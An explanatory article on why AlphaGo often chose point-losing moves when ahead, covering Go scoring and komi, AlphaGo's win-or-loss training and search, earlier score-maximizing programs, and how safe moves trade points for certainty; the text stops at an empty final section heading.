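# Why AlphaGo gave up points when it was ahead

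## How Go is scored, and the matches AlphaGo played

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays Go, the East Asian board game in which two players compete to surround territory. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built it. Between October 2015 and May 2017, AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui, then Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, and then Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player at the time. People who followed these games found it odd that AlphaGo, once ahead, often chose moves that earned fewer points than other moves open to it. It won its first game against Ke Jie by half a point, the smallest possible margin. How odd these choices were depends on what a point in Go is worth.

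### Counting the board

Black and White take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections, called points, of a 19 by 19 grid. Black goes first. Stones don't move once placed, but a player can capture an opponent's stone, or a connected group of them, by filling every empty point next to it. Captured stones are taken off the board. As the game goes on, the stones form walls, and the empty points behind a wall become territory. The opponent could still place a stone there, but it would be captured. The game ends when both players pass.

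When the game ends, players count the score in one of two ways. Area scoring, used in the Chinese rules, gives a player one point for each of their stones still alive on the board and one for each empty intersection those stones enclose. Territory scoring, used in Japan and Korea, gives points for enclosed empty intersections and captured stones, but not for stones on the board.

These sound quite different, but they nearly always agree to within a point. NRICH, a mathematics teaching project, relates them with a little bookkeeping:

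Area(Black) = Territory(Black) + Safe(Black)

Stones(Black) = Safe(Black) + Captured(Black)

Here Safe(Black) is the number of black stones alive at the end, Stones(Black) is every stone Black played, and Captured(Black) is the number White took. The same equations hold for White. Combine all four and the safe stones cancel, which leaves:

Black's lead by area = Black's lead by territory + (stones Black played − stones White played)

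The players alternate, so the term in brackets is 1 if Black made the last move and 0 if White did. According to KataGo Books, a site of computer analyses of small-board Go, the last move is by far the most common reason the two counts differ. AlphaGo's matches used the Chinese rules, so scores from here on are area scores unless otherwise stated.

### Where the half point comes from

Moving first is an advantage in Go. White gets points in compensation, called komi, and in AlphaGo's matches komi was 7.5. Suppose that at the end Black holds 184 points and White holds 177:

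184 + 177 = 361

184 − 177 = 7

7 − 7.5 = −0.5

Black can hold more of the board than White and still lose by half a point, because White receives komi, a set number of points for moving second. Scores on the board are whole numbers, so the half point in komi prevents draws.

As DrStraw points out in *What is the theoretical perfect komi under area scoring?*, the two totals must add up to 361, so it is enough to count one colour and compare it with half the board, 180.5. A komi of 7.5 raises Black's threshold by half that amount, to 184.25, so Black loses with 184 points and wins with 185.

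The same fact restricts which margins can occur. If Black holds B points, White holds 361 − B, and Black's lead is 2B − 361, which is always odd. When a point changes hands, the lead changes by two. With 184, 183 or 182 points, Black loses by 0.5, 2.5 or 4.5. With 185 or 186, Black wins by 1.5 or 3.5. White can't win by 1.5. If White wins by half a point, losing one more point to Black would have meant losing the game by 1.5.

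As a result, some changes in komi don't affect who wins. In the forum thread *Question regarding AGA vs Territory/Area scoring*, one player asked why anyone uses a komi of 7.5 when 8 would give the same results. Under either komi, Black loses with a lead of 7 and wins with a lead of 9. HermanHiddema replied that one set of area rules, the Ing rules, does use 8.

The reply also gives the exception to the odd-number rule, which is a seki, a standoff in which opposing groups share empty points that neither player can fill without losing stones. If the number of shared points is odd, an even number is left to divide between the players, so the lead is even. The forum post *Rare case of Territory Scoring and Area Scoring in real pro games* estimates that this happens in one professional game in thousands, perhaps in tens of thousands, and describes one from the final of Taiwan's Haifong Cup. Black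 led by 8 on the board and won by half a point after a komi of 7.5. Under territory scoring, with its usual komi of 6.5, Black would have led by only 6 and White would have won.

The choice of rules can change the winner even without a seki. If White made the last move on the 184 to 177 board, Black's lead by territory is also 7. With a komi of 6.5, Black then wins by half a point, whereas under area scoring Black loses by half a point. The same post gives a rough estimate that the two methods produce different winners in one professional game out of 50.

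### The endgame, sente and resignation

Early in a game of Go, nobody can say exactly how many points a move is worth. A stone in the middle of an empty region might help build territory, help attack the opponent's stones, or turn out to be useless fifty moves later. By the endgame, the borders between territories are nearly complete and the remaining moves mostly settle the gaps. Each of these moves affects only a few points, which a player can count.

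The size of an endgame move is the difference between the result if Black plays there first and the result if White does. *Go endgame values with area counting* (2025) works through a corner position with five points at stake, where White can make a seki by moving first. If Black moves first, Black gets all five points. If White moves first, White gets three and Black gets none. Black's lead in the corner is either +5 or −3, so the move is worth eight points under area scoring. Territory scoring makes the same move worth six, because it doesn't count the stone that either player would place there. For the same reason, a neutral point between two finished walls is worth nothing under territory scoring but one point under area scoring to whoever fills it.

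Besides a move's size, players consider whether the opponent has to answer it. A move is sente if it threatens something so large that the opponent must reply immediately, so the player who made it keeps the gain and moves again. A move that the opponent can safely ignore is gote. It may gain more, but it lets the opponent choose where to play next. Good endgame play mostly means taking the sente gains first, then the gote moves from largest to smallest, while watching for times when that order should change.

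Professionals do this very accurately, often to the exact point. Amateurs are less accurate, but many endgame choices are easy. If two moves close the same border and one leaves a player a point worse off with no gain elsewhere, a club player will see it. Go players call a move slack when it gains fewer points than another available move, whatever the reason for playing it.

Many games end before the score is counted because a player who sees no way to win resigns, which is normal etiquette among professionals. Game records show a win by resignation as W+R for White or B+R for Black, while a counted game has a number in place of the R. AlphaGo could also resign, and in its match against Lee Sedol it did so when its own estimate of its chance of winning fell below 20%.

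### The versions and the matches

"AlphaGo" refers to four programs that differ greatly in strength. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2016) describes AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015. AlphaGo Lee, a similar design with larger neural networks, beat Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals around New Year 2017 and then beat Ke Jie (DeepMind, 2017). AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, and its published games are against itself and its predecessors.

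*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the October 2017 paper by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues that introduced Zero, gives Elo ratings for all four versions. A gap of 200 points means that the stronger side wins about three games in four. Fan was rated 3,144, Lee 3,739, Master 4,858 and Zero 5,185. Zero beat Lee by 100 games to 0 and Master by 89 to 11.

The ratings matter because if AlphaGo had been weak, that alone would explain why it gave up points. Lee Sedol judged from the games against Fan Hui that the version playing then was at the top of the amateur level, below a professional. Master, a later version, was clearly stronger than that.

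| Opponent | Version | Dates and place | Result for AlphaGo | How the games ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui | Fan | 5–9 October 2015, London | 5–0 | Game 1 by count, AlphaGo (White) by 2.5 points; Fan resigned the other four |
| Lee Sedol | Lee | 9–15 March 2016, Seoul | 4–1 | Lee resigned four; AlphaGo resigned game 4 |
| Ke Jie | Master | 23–27 May 2017, Wuzhen | 3–0 | Game 1 by count, AlphaGo (White) by 0.5 points; Ke resigned the other two |

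*Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond, 2016) describes the London match as the first that a program won against a professional. Fan Hui also played five faster, informal games there and won two.

Only two of these thirteen games were counted, and they ended with the two smallest margins by which White can win. Those margins alone don't prove that AlphaGo was coasting. A professional who is 20 points behind resigns, so the games that are counted are mostly close, whoever is playing and however hard they try. The other eleven games ended in resignation, so they have no margin. Any case that AlphaGo gave up points therefore has to rest on particular moves for which someone can show a better one.

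*AlphaGo*, a game archive hosted by the Dutch research institute CWI, includes three counted games that AlphaGo played against itself. They ended W+2.5, B+1.5 and W+0.5, which all fit the two-point steps. Fourteen of Master's 60 online games also went to a count, and five of those ended on margins, such as W+1.5 and B+4.5, that area scoring with a komi of 7.5 can't produce without an odd seki. Five odd sekis in fourteen games is not believable, so those games probably used territory scoring, under which the lead before komi can be any whole number.

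AlphaGo gave up points with a single move in a game against a team of five Chinese professionals, played the same week as its match with Ke Jie. Near the end, the team tried a tricky move that might have gained them a point or two. AlphaGo's reply gave them much more than that, but AlphaGo was so far ahead that the result didn't change, and the team resigned.

By then AlphaGo was stronger than any human player, yet when it was ahead it repeatedly played moves that an amateur could recognize as losing points.

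## How AlphaGo was built to win and not to win by more

AlphaGo's designers built it to maximize a number that depended only on whether it won or lost, not on the margin. A win by 20 points and a win by half a point counted the same, both in training and when it searched for a move during a match. The 2016 paper by Silver and colleagues describes in detail how AlphaGo Fan used that number, from the end of a training game to the choice of a move.

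### Training on wins and losses

AlphaGo learned partly by reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward in future. Its reward is zero after every move until the game ends. Then the program counts the board, and the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. Silver and colleagues call this outcome z. With a komi of 7.5, it works out as:

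z for Black = the sign of (Black's points − White's points − 7.5)

Draws can't happen with this komi, so the game's outcome, z, is always +1 or −1. Capturing a large group or leading by 30 points at move 150 brings no reward of its own and helps only if the game ends in a win.

DeepMind used z to train two neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. The first is the policy network, which takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate people, using about 30 million positions from strong players' games on the online server KGS. It learned to predict the human move 57% of the time. This stage used neither the score nor the winner.

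A copy of the network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training procedure adjusted the weights, written ρ, once for every move the network had played:

change in ρ ∝ z × ∂ log p(a | s) / ∂ρ

Here p(a | s) is the probability the network gave to move a in position s, and the derivative is the direction to shift the weights to make that move more likely. The update makes every move the network played in that game slightly more likely if z is +1 and slightly less likely if z is −1. It is just as strong after a win by half a point as after a win by 60. In an easily won game, a slack endgame move is reinforced as much as the brilliant move that won it.

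DeepMind ran 1.28 million games in a day, in 10,000 batches of 128. The resulting network won more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people.

The second network is the value network. It takes a position and produces a single number v between −1 and +1, which is a prediction of z for the player to move. DeepMind trained it by regression, which means showing it positions along with the outcomes that followed and shrinking the squared error:

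change in θ ∝ (z − v(s)) × ∂v(s) / ∂θ

where θ stands for this network's weights. If the network gave a position 0.2 and the player went on to win, v for that position goes up a little.

The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average of z. If a player wins from some position with probability p, that average is:

p × (+1) + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Rearranging this gives the win probability, p = (v + 1)/2. A v of 0 means an even game, and a v of 0.6 means an 80% chance of winning. AlphaGo Fan resigned when the value of its best move fell below −0.8, which Silver and colleagues describe as a 10% chance of winning, the same figure the formula gives. The 20% threshold from the match against Lee Sedol corresponds to a v of −0.6.

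DeepMind produced the game outcomes used to train the value network, v, by having the reinforcement-trained policy network play both sides to the end without any search. So v estimates who would win if that policy network, which was much weaker than the full AlphaGo, took over for both players.

When DeepMind trained the network on complete human games, the network partly memorized who had won each one, because all the positions in a game share the same outcome. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then generated 30 million separate games and trained it on one position from each. This made the two errors almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

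The value network's inputs describe the stones, their liberties (the empty points next to a group), possible captures and other features of the position, but they don't include a count of territory. To predict the winner well, the network probably had to compute something like the score internally. However, its only output is v, which training pushes towards the game's result, z, so a larger lead raises v only as far as it makes winning more likely.

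### From a finished rollout to a move

During a match, AlphaGo didn't simply play the policy network's favourite move. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations, averages their results and spends more effort on the moves that do well. Each trial, or simulation, starts from the current position and follows moves down a tree of positions that the search has already explored. At every step it takes the move with the highest total of Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where:

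u(s, a) = c × P(s, a) × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

This is a version of a selection rule known as PUCT. The symbols mean the following:

- s is a position, and a is one of the moves available there.
- Q(s, a) is the average value of the simulations that have gone through that move so far, on the scale from −1 to +1.
- P(s, a) is the prior, the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search.
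- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have tried the move.
- Σ N(s, b) adds up those counts over every move b in the position.
- c is a constant that sets how widely the search explores. DeepMind used 5.

The bonus u is large for a move with a high prior that the search has hardly tried, and it shrinks as the search visits the move more often, so the search mostly follows the prior early on and mostly follows Q later.

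The prior comes from the policy network trained to imitate people. The policy network trained by reinforcement learning was stronger when the two played each other, but AlphaGo played better with the imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best move. So the games that the policy network played against itself influenced AlphaGo's play in a match only through the value network.

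Eventually a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree, at a position called a leaf. AlphaGo evaluates the leaf in two ways and mixes the answers:

V = (1 − λ) × v + λ × z

Here, v is the value network's estimate for the leaf, and z is the result of a rollout, a fast simulated game from the leaf to the end. A small, crude policy picks each move of the rollout in about 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the full policy network. DeepMind set λ to 0.5, so v and z count equally. If v is 0.6, V is 0.8 when AlphaGo wins the rollout and −0.2 when it loses.

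AlphaGo discards the margin of victory when it scores a rollout. Each rollout plays the game to the end, and the program counts the full board. Suppose AlphaGo is White and receives 7.5 points of komi. One rollout ends with 184 points for Black and 177 for White, so White wins by 0.5. Another ends with 150 for Black and 211 for White, so White wins by 68.5. In both cases AlphaGo computes the score but records only its sign, as z = +1. Storing the score as well would have been easy, since it would have added only one number per rollout.

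The value V then travels back up the tree. Every move that the simulation passed through gets one more visit, and its Q becomes the average over all the simulations that have used it:

Q(s, a) = (sum of V over those simulations) / N(s, a)

When its search time is up, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits. This is usually also the move with the highest Q, but the visit count is less sensitive to a few unusual results. If the most-visited move doesn't have the highest Q, AlphaGo searches for longer.

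Rollouts supplied half of every leaf's value and a good deal of the program's strength. Silver and colleagues tested versions of the program with different parts removed, at 5 seconds a move. The full program had an Elo rating of 2,890, which dropped to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without rollouts. Each rollout was a simulated game whose final score was available to use.

Points still affect AlphaGo's choice of moves. Rollouts are full of mistakes, and a player with a 15-point lead can make more of them and still win than a player with a 2-point lead. In a close game, a move that gains points therefore also wins more rollouts, so maximizing the chance of winning looks much like ordinary good play. As the lead grows, an extra point changes the result of fewer rollouts, until several moves can have the same estimated chance of winning.

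### What AlphaGo Zero changed and what it kept

Later versions changed much of this design. For AlphaGo Lee, DeepMind trained the value network on fast games that the whole program, including its search, played against itself, so the outcomes came from much better play.

AlphaGo Zero went further, as its 2017 paper describes. It has one network where Fan had separate ones, with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the value v. It also has no rollouts, so the value of a leaf is simply v. Its training minimizes the following quantity:

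(z − v)² − π · log p + a small penalty on large weights

The first term is the same regression as before, where z is still +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second term, π is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. This term trains the policy output to favor the moves the search visited most, so that the next search starts from a better prior.

AlphaGo Fan discards the margin of victory thousands of times while searching for a single move, because it reduces the final score of each rollout to a win or a loss. AlphaGo Zero has no rollouts, so it discards the margin once per training game, when the program counts the finished board and records only the winner in z. Zero's value estimate v is trained to predict z, so it doesn't account for the margin when Zero plays a match.

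The prior also changed, probably in the same direction. AlphaGo Fan's prior was learned from the moves of human players, who don't usually give up points for nothing, while AlphaGo Zero's was learned from its own searches, which had compared moves only by their chance of winning.

AlphaGo Master, the version that beat Ke Jie, used AlphaGo Zero's network design, training method and search, but DeepMind started its training from human games and kept the rollouts and hand-designed inputs of AlphaGo Lee. All four versions share the win-or-loss target.

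### Programs that averaged the score

The score was the obvious measure of a move, and Go programs used it for years. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) introduced the idea of choosing a move by playing random games. Its program, Gobble, played many nearly random games to the end, scored each final board, and preferred the moves with the best average. Thirteen years later, *Monte Carlo Go Has a Way to Go* (Yoshimoto, Yoshizoe and colleagues, 2006) still defined the value of a position as the average final score of the random games played from it. It also measured mistakes in points, and estimated that a random move on the small 9 by 9 board lost about 2 points in the opening and about 5 near the endgame.

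An average score seems like a sensible thing to maximize. More points are better, and a bigger lead is presumably a safer one. The trouble shows up when two moves differ in how risky they are. Suppose move A wins by 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by 1, while move B wins by 10 points 80% of the time and otherwise loses by 10. (With a komi of 7.5 real margins end in a half, but round numbers are easier to follow.)

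| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 90% | 80% |
| Average margin | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 |
| Average z | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 |

A program that averages scores picks move B, because its average is 6 and the other move's is 0.8, but it loses twice as often as it would with the other move. Playing more random games doesn't help, because those are the true averages and extra games only make the estimates more precise.

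Margins smaller than 10 points can cause the same problem. If B still wins 80% of the time, its average is higher than A's whenever its margins are larger than about 1.3 points. If the margins stay at 10 points but B becomes riskier, the program keeps choosing B until B's chance of winning falls to 54%, even though A wins 90% of the time.

AlphaGo's search would eventually settle on A. Suppose the prior is 10% for A and 50% for B, perhaps because most people would play B. If Q stays fixed at 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B, and we ignore all other moves, the PUCT rule with c = 5 gives B about 70 of the first 100 visits, about 350 of the first 1,000, and only about 1,200 of the first 10,000. A gets the rest. AlphaGo then plays A and wins by a point in nine games out of ten.

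Random games make the averaging problem worse because their biggest margins tend to come from blunders, such as a player losing a huge group that any real opponent would have saved. One such blunder can swing the score by 60 points and outweigh dozens of games decided by a point or two. When the program only counts wins, a game with a blunder like this counts the same as any other.

### Chen's argument for the chance of winning

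The argument against maximizing territory scores predates the change in Monte Carlo programs and arose from work on a different kind of program. Chen (2004), in *Maximizing the chance of winning in searching Go game trees*, pointed out that maximizing the score would be right if the players were gambling at a dollar a point, but in a tournament a win by one point is worth as much as a win by a hundred.

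Chen described a game that his program, Go Intellect, lost at a computer Go championship. Playing Black, it was about 20 points ahead, but one of its groups on the left side was still in danger. Protecting the group would have practically won the game, but Go Intellect compared moves by territory and chose another move that seemed to gain more. White then killed the group and won.

His remedy was to convert the territory estimate into a chance of winning. When no groups are in danger and the players have made at least 100 moves, he used:

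chance of winning = 0.5 × (1 + S/F)

S is the estimated lead in points. F is the number of places where the borders between groups are still open, which measures how much of the game is left. With a lead of 20 and 40 open places, the estimated chance of winning is 75%. That figure is for a program of the time, and Chen adds that a 20-point lead at move 130 would be close to a sure win for human experts. If the lead is larger than F, the formula returns 100%, and further points don't change the result.

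When some groups are in danger, the method lists the possible outcomes of the fighting, gives each a probability, converts each resulting score into a chance of winning, and takes the weighted average. This is the same calculation as for moves A and B, with more outcomes.

The argument is convincing, but the test results were mixed. The new evaluation worked well when there was no fighting on the board, but when there was, the experimental version of Go Intellect did slightly worse than the ordinary one because it couldn't estimate the probabilities of the different outcomes accurately enough. Chen got better results from compromises. One was to keep the territory score but add 10 points when the estimated chance of winning was above 99% and subtract 10 when it was below 1%. Another was to keep the score unchanged and shift the program towards defence when it was probably winning and towards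 attack when it was probably losing.

Chen had an objective that matched the tournament rules but no good way to measure it. A program that plays 1,000 random games and wins 700 can estimate its chance of winning at 70%, without anyone writing a formula for open borders or guessing the odds of a fight. The estimate is only as good as the play in those games, but so was the average score, which comes from the same games.

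### The switch to counting wins

The switch from score to win rate happened in 2006 in Crazy Stone, a Go program by the French computer scientist Rémi Coulom. The program combined random games with a growing search tree, an early form of the method AlphaGo used. Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes a version that valued each simulation by the score of the game. Cazenave's *Playing the Right Atari* reports that by the time Crazy Stone won the 9 by 9 tournament at that year's Computer Olympiad, it was using the percentage of games won instead.

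The results in the two papers are almost comparable enough to show how much strength this added. Both Coulom and Cazenave tested their programs on the 9 by 9 board against GNU Go 3.6, a free program of the conventional type. Coulom tested the version of Crazy Stone that averaged scores, while Cazenave rebuilt Crazy Stone to use the percentage of wins instead. Coulom's time limits were 4, 8 and 16 minutes a game, or 8, 16 and 32 seconds a move if each side makes about 30 moves. Cazenave happened to test the same three times per move.

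| Time per move | Coulom, average score | Cazenave, percentage of wins |
|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | 25% | 30% |
| 16 seconds | 32% | 36% |
| 32 seconds | 36% | 41% |

The program that counted wins did better by 4 or 5 percentage points each time. Luck alone could explain a gap this small in matches of 100 games (Coulom) and 200 games (Cazenave). Cazenave's program also ran on a different machine and used a newer rule for choosing which moves to explore. We therefore can't tell from these two sets of results whether the gain from counting wins is larger or smaller than this.

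Counting wins became the normal way to build a Go program all the same. Coulom (2007), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, a set of slides for a workshop in Japan, gives the selection rule in terms of wins:

UCB = W/N + c × √(log t / N)

W is the number of random games won after a move, N is the number played after it, t is the number played after all the moves together, and c again controls exploration. W/N corresponds to Q in AlphaGo. The rule has no prior, which is PUCT's main addition. By then Crazy Stone was competitive on the full-sized board, where it had beaten the program KCC Igo 15 games to 4.

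The slides also have a section on playing style, which includes the heading "Win by 0.5, Lose by a lot". They date from nine and a half years before AlphaGo's first game against Ke Jie. By then, people who wrote Go programs knew that a program that counts wins tends to win by tiny margins, and they had seen this in programs far weaker than AlphaGo.

The slides mention ideas from another program, RLGO, by David Silver, later the first author of both AlphaGo papers. By the time he and his colleagues built AlphaGo, win-or-loss rewards had been standard for years. They describe the reinforcement stage as adjusting the policy "towards the correct goal of winning games", but there they are contrasting winning with predicting human moves, not with winning by more points.

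The DeepMind team also knew that dynamic komi could make a program play for points without changing the reward. This technique alters the komi in the program's calculations, so that the program evaluates a nearly won position as close again. Their paper lists it among the techniques that AlphaGo did not use. It would have been awkward to add, since DeepMind had trained the value network only for a komi of 7.5. For the same reason, the team kept the komi at 7.5 even in test games where the opponent got extra stones at the start.

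Go programmers kept arguing about whether to ignore the score completely. Ben Shoemaker wrote on their mailing list that playing only to win seemed to be the strongest strategy so far. But he saw no proof that a combination of strategies would always be weaker, and thought the answer might depend on how each program evaluated positions. Some later programs again used the score to help choose moves.

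## Giving up points to reduce risk

A Go player who is ahead can sometimes raise the chance of winning with a slack move, which earns fewer points, if it removes some of the ways the game could still go wrong. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, explained AlphaGo's play this way after its first game against Ke Jie, telling reporters that it takes "what it thinks is the most certain path to victory, with less risk" (VentureBeat, *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks*, 2017).

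AlphaGo avoids risk without a separate setting for caution. If a group might die, some continuations in its search end with the group dead and the game lost. Those losses lower the estimated chance of winning for any move that leaves the group in danger.

### When certainty is worth more than points

A simple model shows how many points certainty is worth. Suppose the final margin follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and spread σ. About two thirds of results then fall within σ points of μ. The player wins if the margin is above zero, so:

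P(win) = Φ(μ/σ)

Φ(x) is the share of the area under a standard bell curve to the left of x. Go has no element of chance, so σ stands for what the players can't foresee, mostly how the unfinished fights will turn out and what mistakes each side will make.

| | Expected margin μ | Spread σ | μ/σ | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp move | 8 | 8 | 1 | 84% |
| Safe move | 4 | 2 | 2 | 98% |

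The safe move halves the expected margin, but the player now loses about 2 games in 100 instead of 16.

In general, the move with the smaller expected margin is the better choice when its μ/σ is higher. For a player who is ahead, this means that the fraction of the lead given up must be smaller than the fraction of the spread removed. Here the player gives up half the lead to remove three quarters of the spread. Even giving up 6 of the 8 points for the same reduction would only bring the chance of winning back down to 84%.

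For small changes, removing one point of spread is worth μ/σ points of margin. If σ is 8, a player who is 16 points ahead can afford to pay two points for it, a player who is 4 ahead can afford half a point, and a player in an even game should pay nothing. (For a player who is behind, uncertainty helps.)

AlphaGo's play roughly fits this. In *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, Manning, the referee, describes its style as "not very aggressive as long as it's not behind". But it wasn't always cautious. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) shows a game in which AlphaGo had little secure territory and made an exchange that strengthened White for certain, in return for influence that might later become points. A program that always played safe would avoid such exchanges.

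A bell curve is a poor fit when the game depends on one large group, because the results form two clusters, one where the group lives and one where it dies. In Chen's example, Go Intellect had to choose between taking territory and protecting a group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that taking territory leaves Black 26 points ahead if the group lives and 14 behind if it dies, and that the group lives three times out of four. Protecting the group leaves Black 15 points ahead for certain. Taking territory has the higher average, 16 points, but loses one game in four. A bell curve with the same mean and spread would give it an 82% chance of winning, but the true figure is 75%.

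If Black had 20 more points in every case, Black would win by 6 even if the group died. Protecting the group would reduce the spread of possible margins as much as before, but it would not help Black win, because uncertainty about the margin only matters if it could change the winner.

Chen also describes a way to play safe without estimating probabilities. The program counts all of its own endangered groups as dead and all of the opponent's as alive. If this pessimistic score is positive, the program should maximize it, because a positive worst case guarantees the win. Chen thought that Michael Reiss's program Go4++ did this from the start of every game.

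### What safe moves look like on the board

The simplest safe move is to add a stone to a group that is probably already alive. The player gives up whatever they could have gained elsewhere that turn. Players who are ahead also avoid invading the opponent's territory, and Chen points out that programs that maximize territory tend to get this wrong. Their evaluation shows the opponent's territory much reduced after an invasion, so they start an unnecessary fight.

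Some safe moves remove aji, the Go term for latent possibilities in a position, such as a captured stone that might still help its owner. The professional Younggil An called AlphaGo's move 80 in its first game against Lee Sedol slack. In *Four More Games*, Kierulf (2016) wondered whether AlphaGo had already calculated that it was winning and was removing aji to reduce the risk of losing. He said he would love to see the program's evaluation of the move.

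A player who is ahead may also decline a ko, a position where the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever if the rules didn't forbid recapturing immediately. A player who wants to retake the stone must first make a threat elsewhere that the opponent has to answer, and whoever runs out of threats loses the ko. The fate of a large group can depend on who has more threats. In *AlphaGo vs Ke Jie Game discussion*, Uberdude drew the threats in a ko from AlphaGo's second game against Ke Jie. Each side seemed to have three, but AlphaGo had one more that Ke had overlooked. AlphaGo ended the ko by connecting its stones at move 137. According to the American Go E-Journal, this conceded a great deal in the lower left but gained even more in the lower right, so AlphaGo lost nothing overall by settling the position.

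Another safe habit is to answer threats that a bolder player might ignore. In the forum thread *possible to improve AlphaGo in endgame*, Spight describes one such rule, sentestrat, from the mathematician Elwyn Berlekamp. The player answers every move by the opponent that raises the temperature of the board, which is roughly the value of moving next. If moving next was worth 6 points before the threat, the opponent can gain no more than about 6, barring a ko or a mistake. Spight disliked letting the opponent dictate his moves, but he thought the rule worth considering for a player who is far enough ahead.

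At the end of the second game against Ke Jie, AlphaGo, playing Black, settled a weak group in the upper left of the board. With columns lettered from A at the left edge and rows numbered up to 19 at the top, Black has three loosely placed stones on the left side at B13, C12 and E12. White has stones just above them at B14, C13 and D14, and below them at C8 and E9, so the three black stones have little room to make a living shape. Near the corner, White has a stone at C16, and Black has a lone stone at E17 that White has just weakened by playing at H17.

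Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating on the game, had expected Black to play around C10 at some point to give the three stones a base. AlphaGo instead played C17, right against White's corner stone. While White captured the new stone with B17, C18 and D17, AlphaGo played D16, C15, C14 and then B15. These moves left White's stone at B14 with only one empty point next to it. Capturing that stone would settle the black group, and Ke Jie resigned.

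AlphaGo gave up its position in the corner and in return secured a group that White could still have attacked. Uberdude doesn't count the points on each side of the trade, so AlphaGo may not have lost any points overall.

AlphaGo's win rate rose during a stretch of solid play in its fifth game against Lee Sedol. *Challenge Match*, Fan's commentary for DeepMind, puts it at 84% after move 90. Lee then moved to reduce White's center. AlphaGo didn't defend it, and at move 100 played a one-space jump that Fan thought was solid enough to show that AlphaGo rated its position highly. At move 106 it protected a corner, and its win rate was 86%. The solid moves may not account for the whole increase, because AlphaGo also rated Lee's play in between as poor.

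### How people protect a lead

Strong players do much the same. In the thread where Spight described sentestrat, yamiyodare had asked whether AlphaGo could learn to win by more. Dave Sigaty replied that professionals who judge themselves ahead may also reduce uncertainty instead of maximizing points, and that this was not unusual.

Lee Sedol seems to have done so in that fifth game, with bad results. He had just captured some white stones on the left and was pleased with his position. At move 79 he could either extend a threatened group into the center or make it safer where it was, and he made it safer. Fan thinks Lee would have extended in perhaps nine games out of ten from that position, and blames the choice on a sense of superiority after the capture. AlphaGo's win rate was already above 70% by then, and 76% one move later, so Lee probably didn't have the lead he was protecting.

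Professionals can misjudge a lead badly even without the pressure of a match. In Fan's commentary *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, the professionals Gu Li and Zhou Ruiyang studied a game that AlphaGo played against itself and called it "totally onesided" in White's favor. AlphaGo estimated White's chance of winning at 51.5%. When Fan told them this, they said that professionals often feel sure of a tremendous advantage, but then a few soft moves reverse it.

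Later in that game, White's move 126 simplified the position at a definite loss of territory. Fan suggests that AlphaGo may favor clear variations, but he calls the move a mistake. AlphaGo's estimates put White slightly behind around this time, with Black's chance of winning at 56% after move 106 and 53% after move 133. Under the model, White had no lead to protect and so should not have given up territory to simplify the position.

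People mostly judge a lead by counting points. Spight defended this in the forum thread, writing that players generally maximize their probability of winning by maximizing the difference in territory, although a player who is ahead can often play safe. Under the model, maximizing territory is right whenever the moves leave the same spread, because a higher μ then always means a higher chance of winning. It is also nearly right in an even game, where small changes in spread hardly affect the chance of winning. It fails when a player is well ahead and the moves differ in risk.

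Mike Novack, another member of the forum, argued that the move with the best chance of winning usually keeps or increases the lead in points, and that people can calculate points but not probabilities. Spight thought people could learn to estimate their chances by betting on professional games in progress. But he expected counting to become more reliable as a game nears its end. His impression was that strong players probably evaluated some endgame positions better than the programs of the time, and he suggested testing this on professional game records.

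People also keep a reserve of points in case they make a mistake. Spight's objection to small moves in a winning position was that a later error might be larger than the lead that remains. How much reserve a player needs depends on how reliable the estimate of the lead is. Take the sharp and safe moves from the table again, and suppose the player's estimate of the lead is typically off by 4 points, whichever move they choose. If this error is independent of the rest of the uncertainty, the two combine like this:

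Sharp move: √(8² + 4²) ≈ 8.9, so μ/σ ≈ 8/8.9 ≈ 0.89

Safe move: √(2² + 4²) ≈ 4.5, so μ/σ ≈ 4/4.5 ≈ 0.89

Both moves now win about 81% of the time. If the typical counting error is larger than 4 points, the sharp move is better, because its extra points also protect against a wrong count. A player who can judge the lead more accurately can give up more of it to reduce risk. In practice, a safe move often also makes the position easier to count, which slightly improves its odds of winning.

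AlphaGo judged positions much better than people, so it could reasonably keep a smaller reserve of points, but it could also be wrong. Redmond had the impression that Master was "sort of closing up shop" in one of its games against AlphaGo Zero, as it had against human players when it estimated that it was winning. In the American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Zero-AlphaGo Master* (2017), he wonders whether Master had misread a 60-move sequence.

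In the American Go E-Journal's *Redmond's AlphaGo-AlphaGo commentaries launched* (2017), Redmond praised Master's ability to simplify complicated positions and end games early when it was ahead in the middle game. He was less happy with its "disturbing habit" of losing several points in the endgame, when there is usually much less risk left to remove.

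## Giving up points when nothing was at stake

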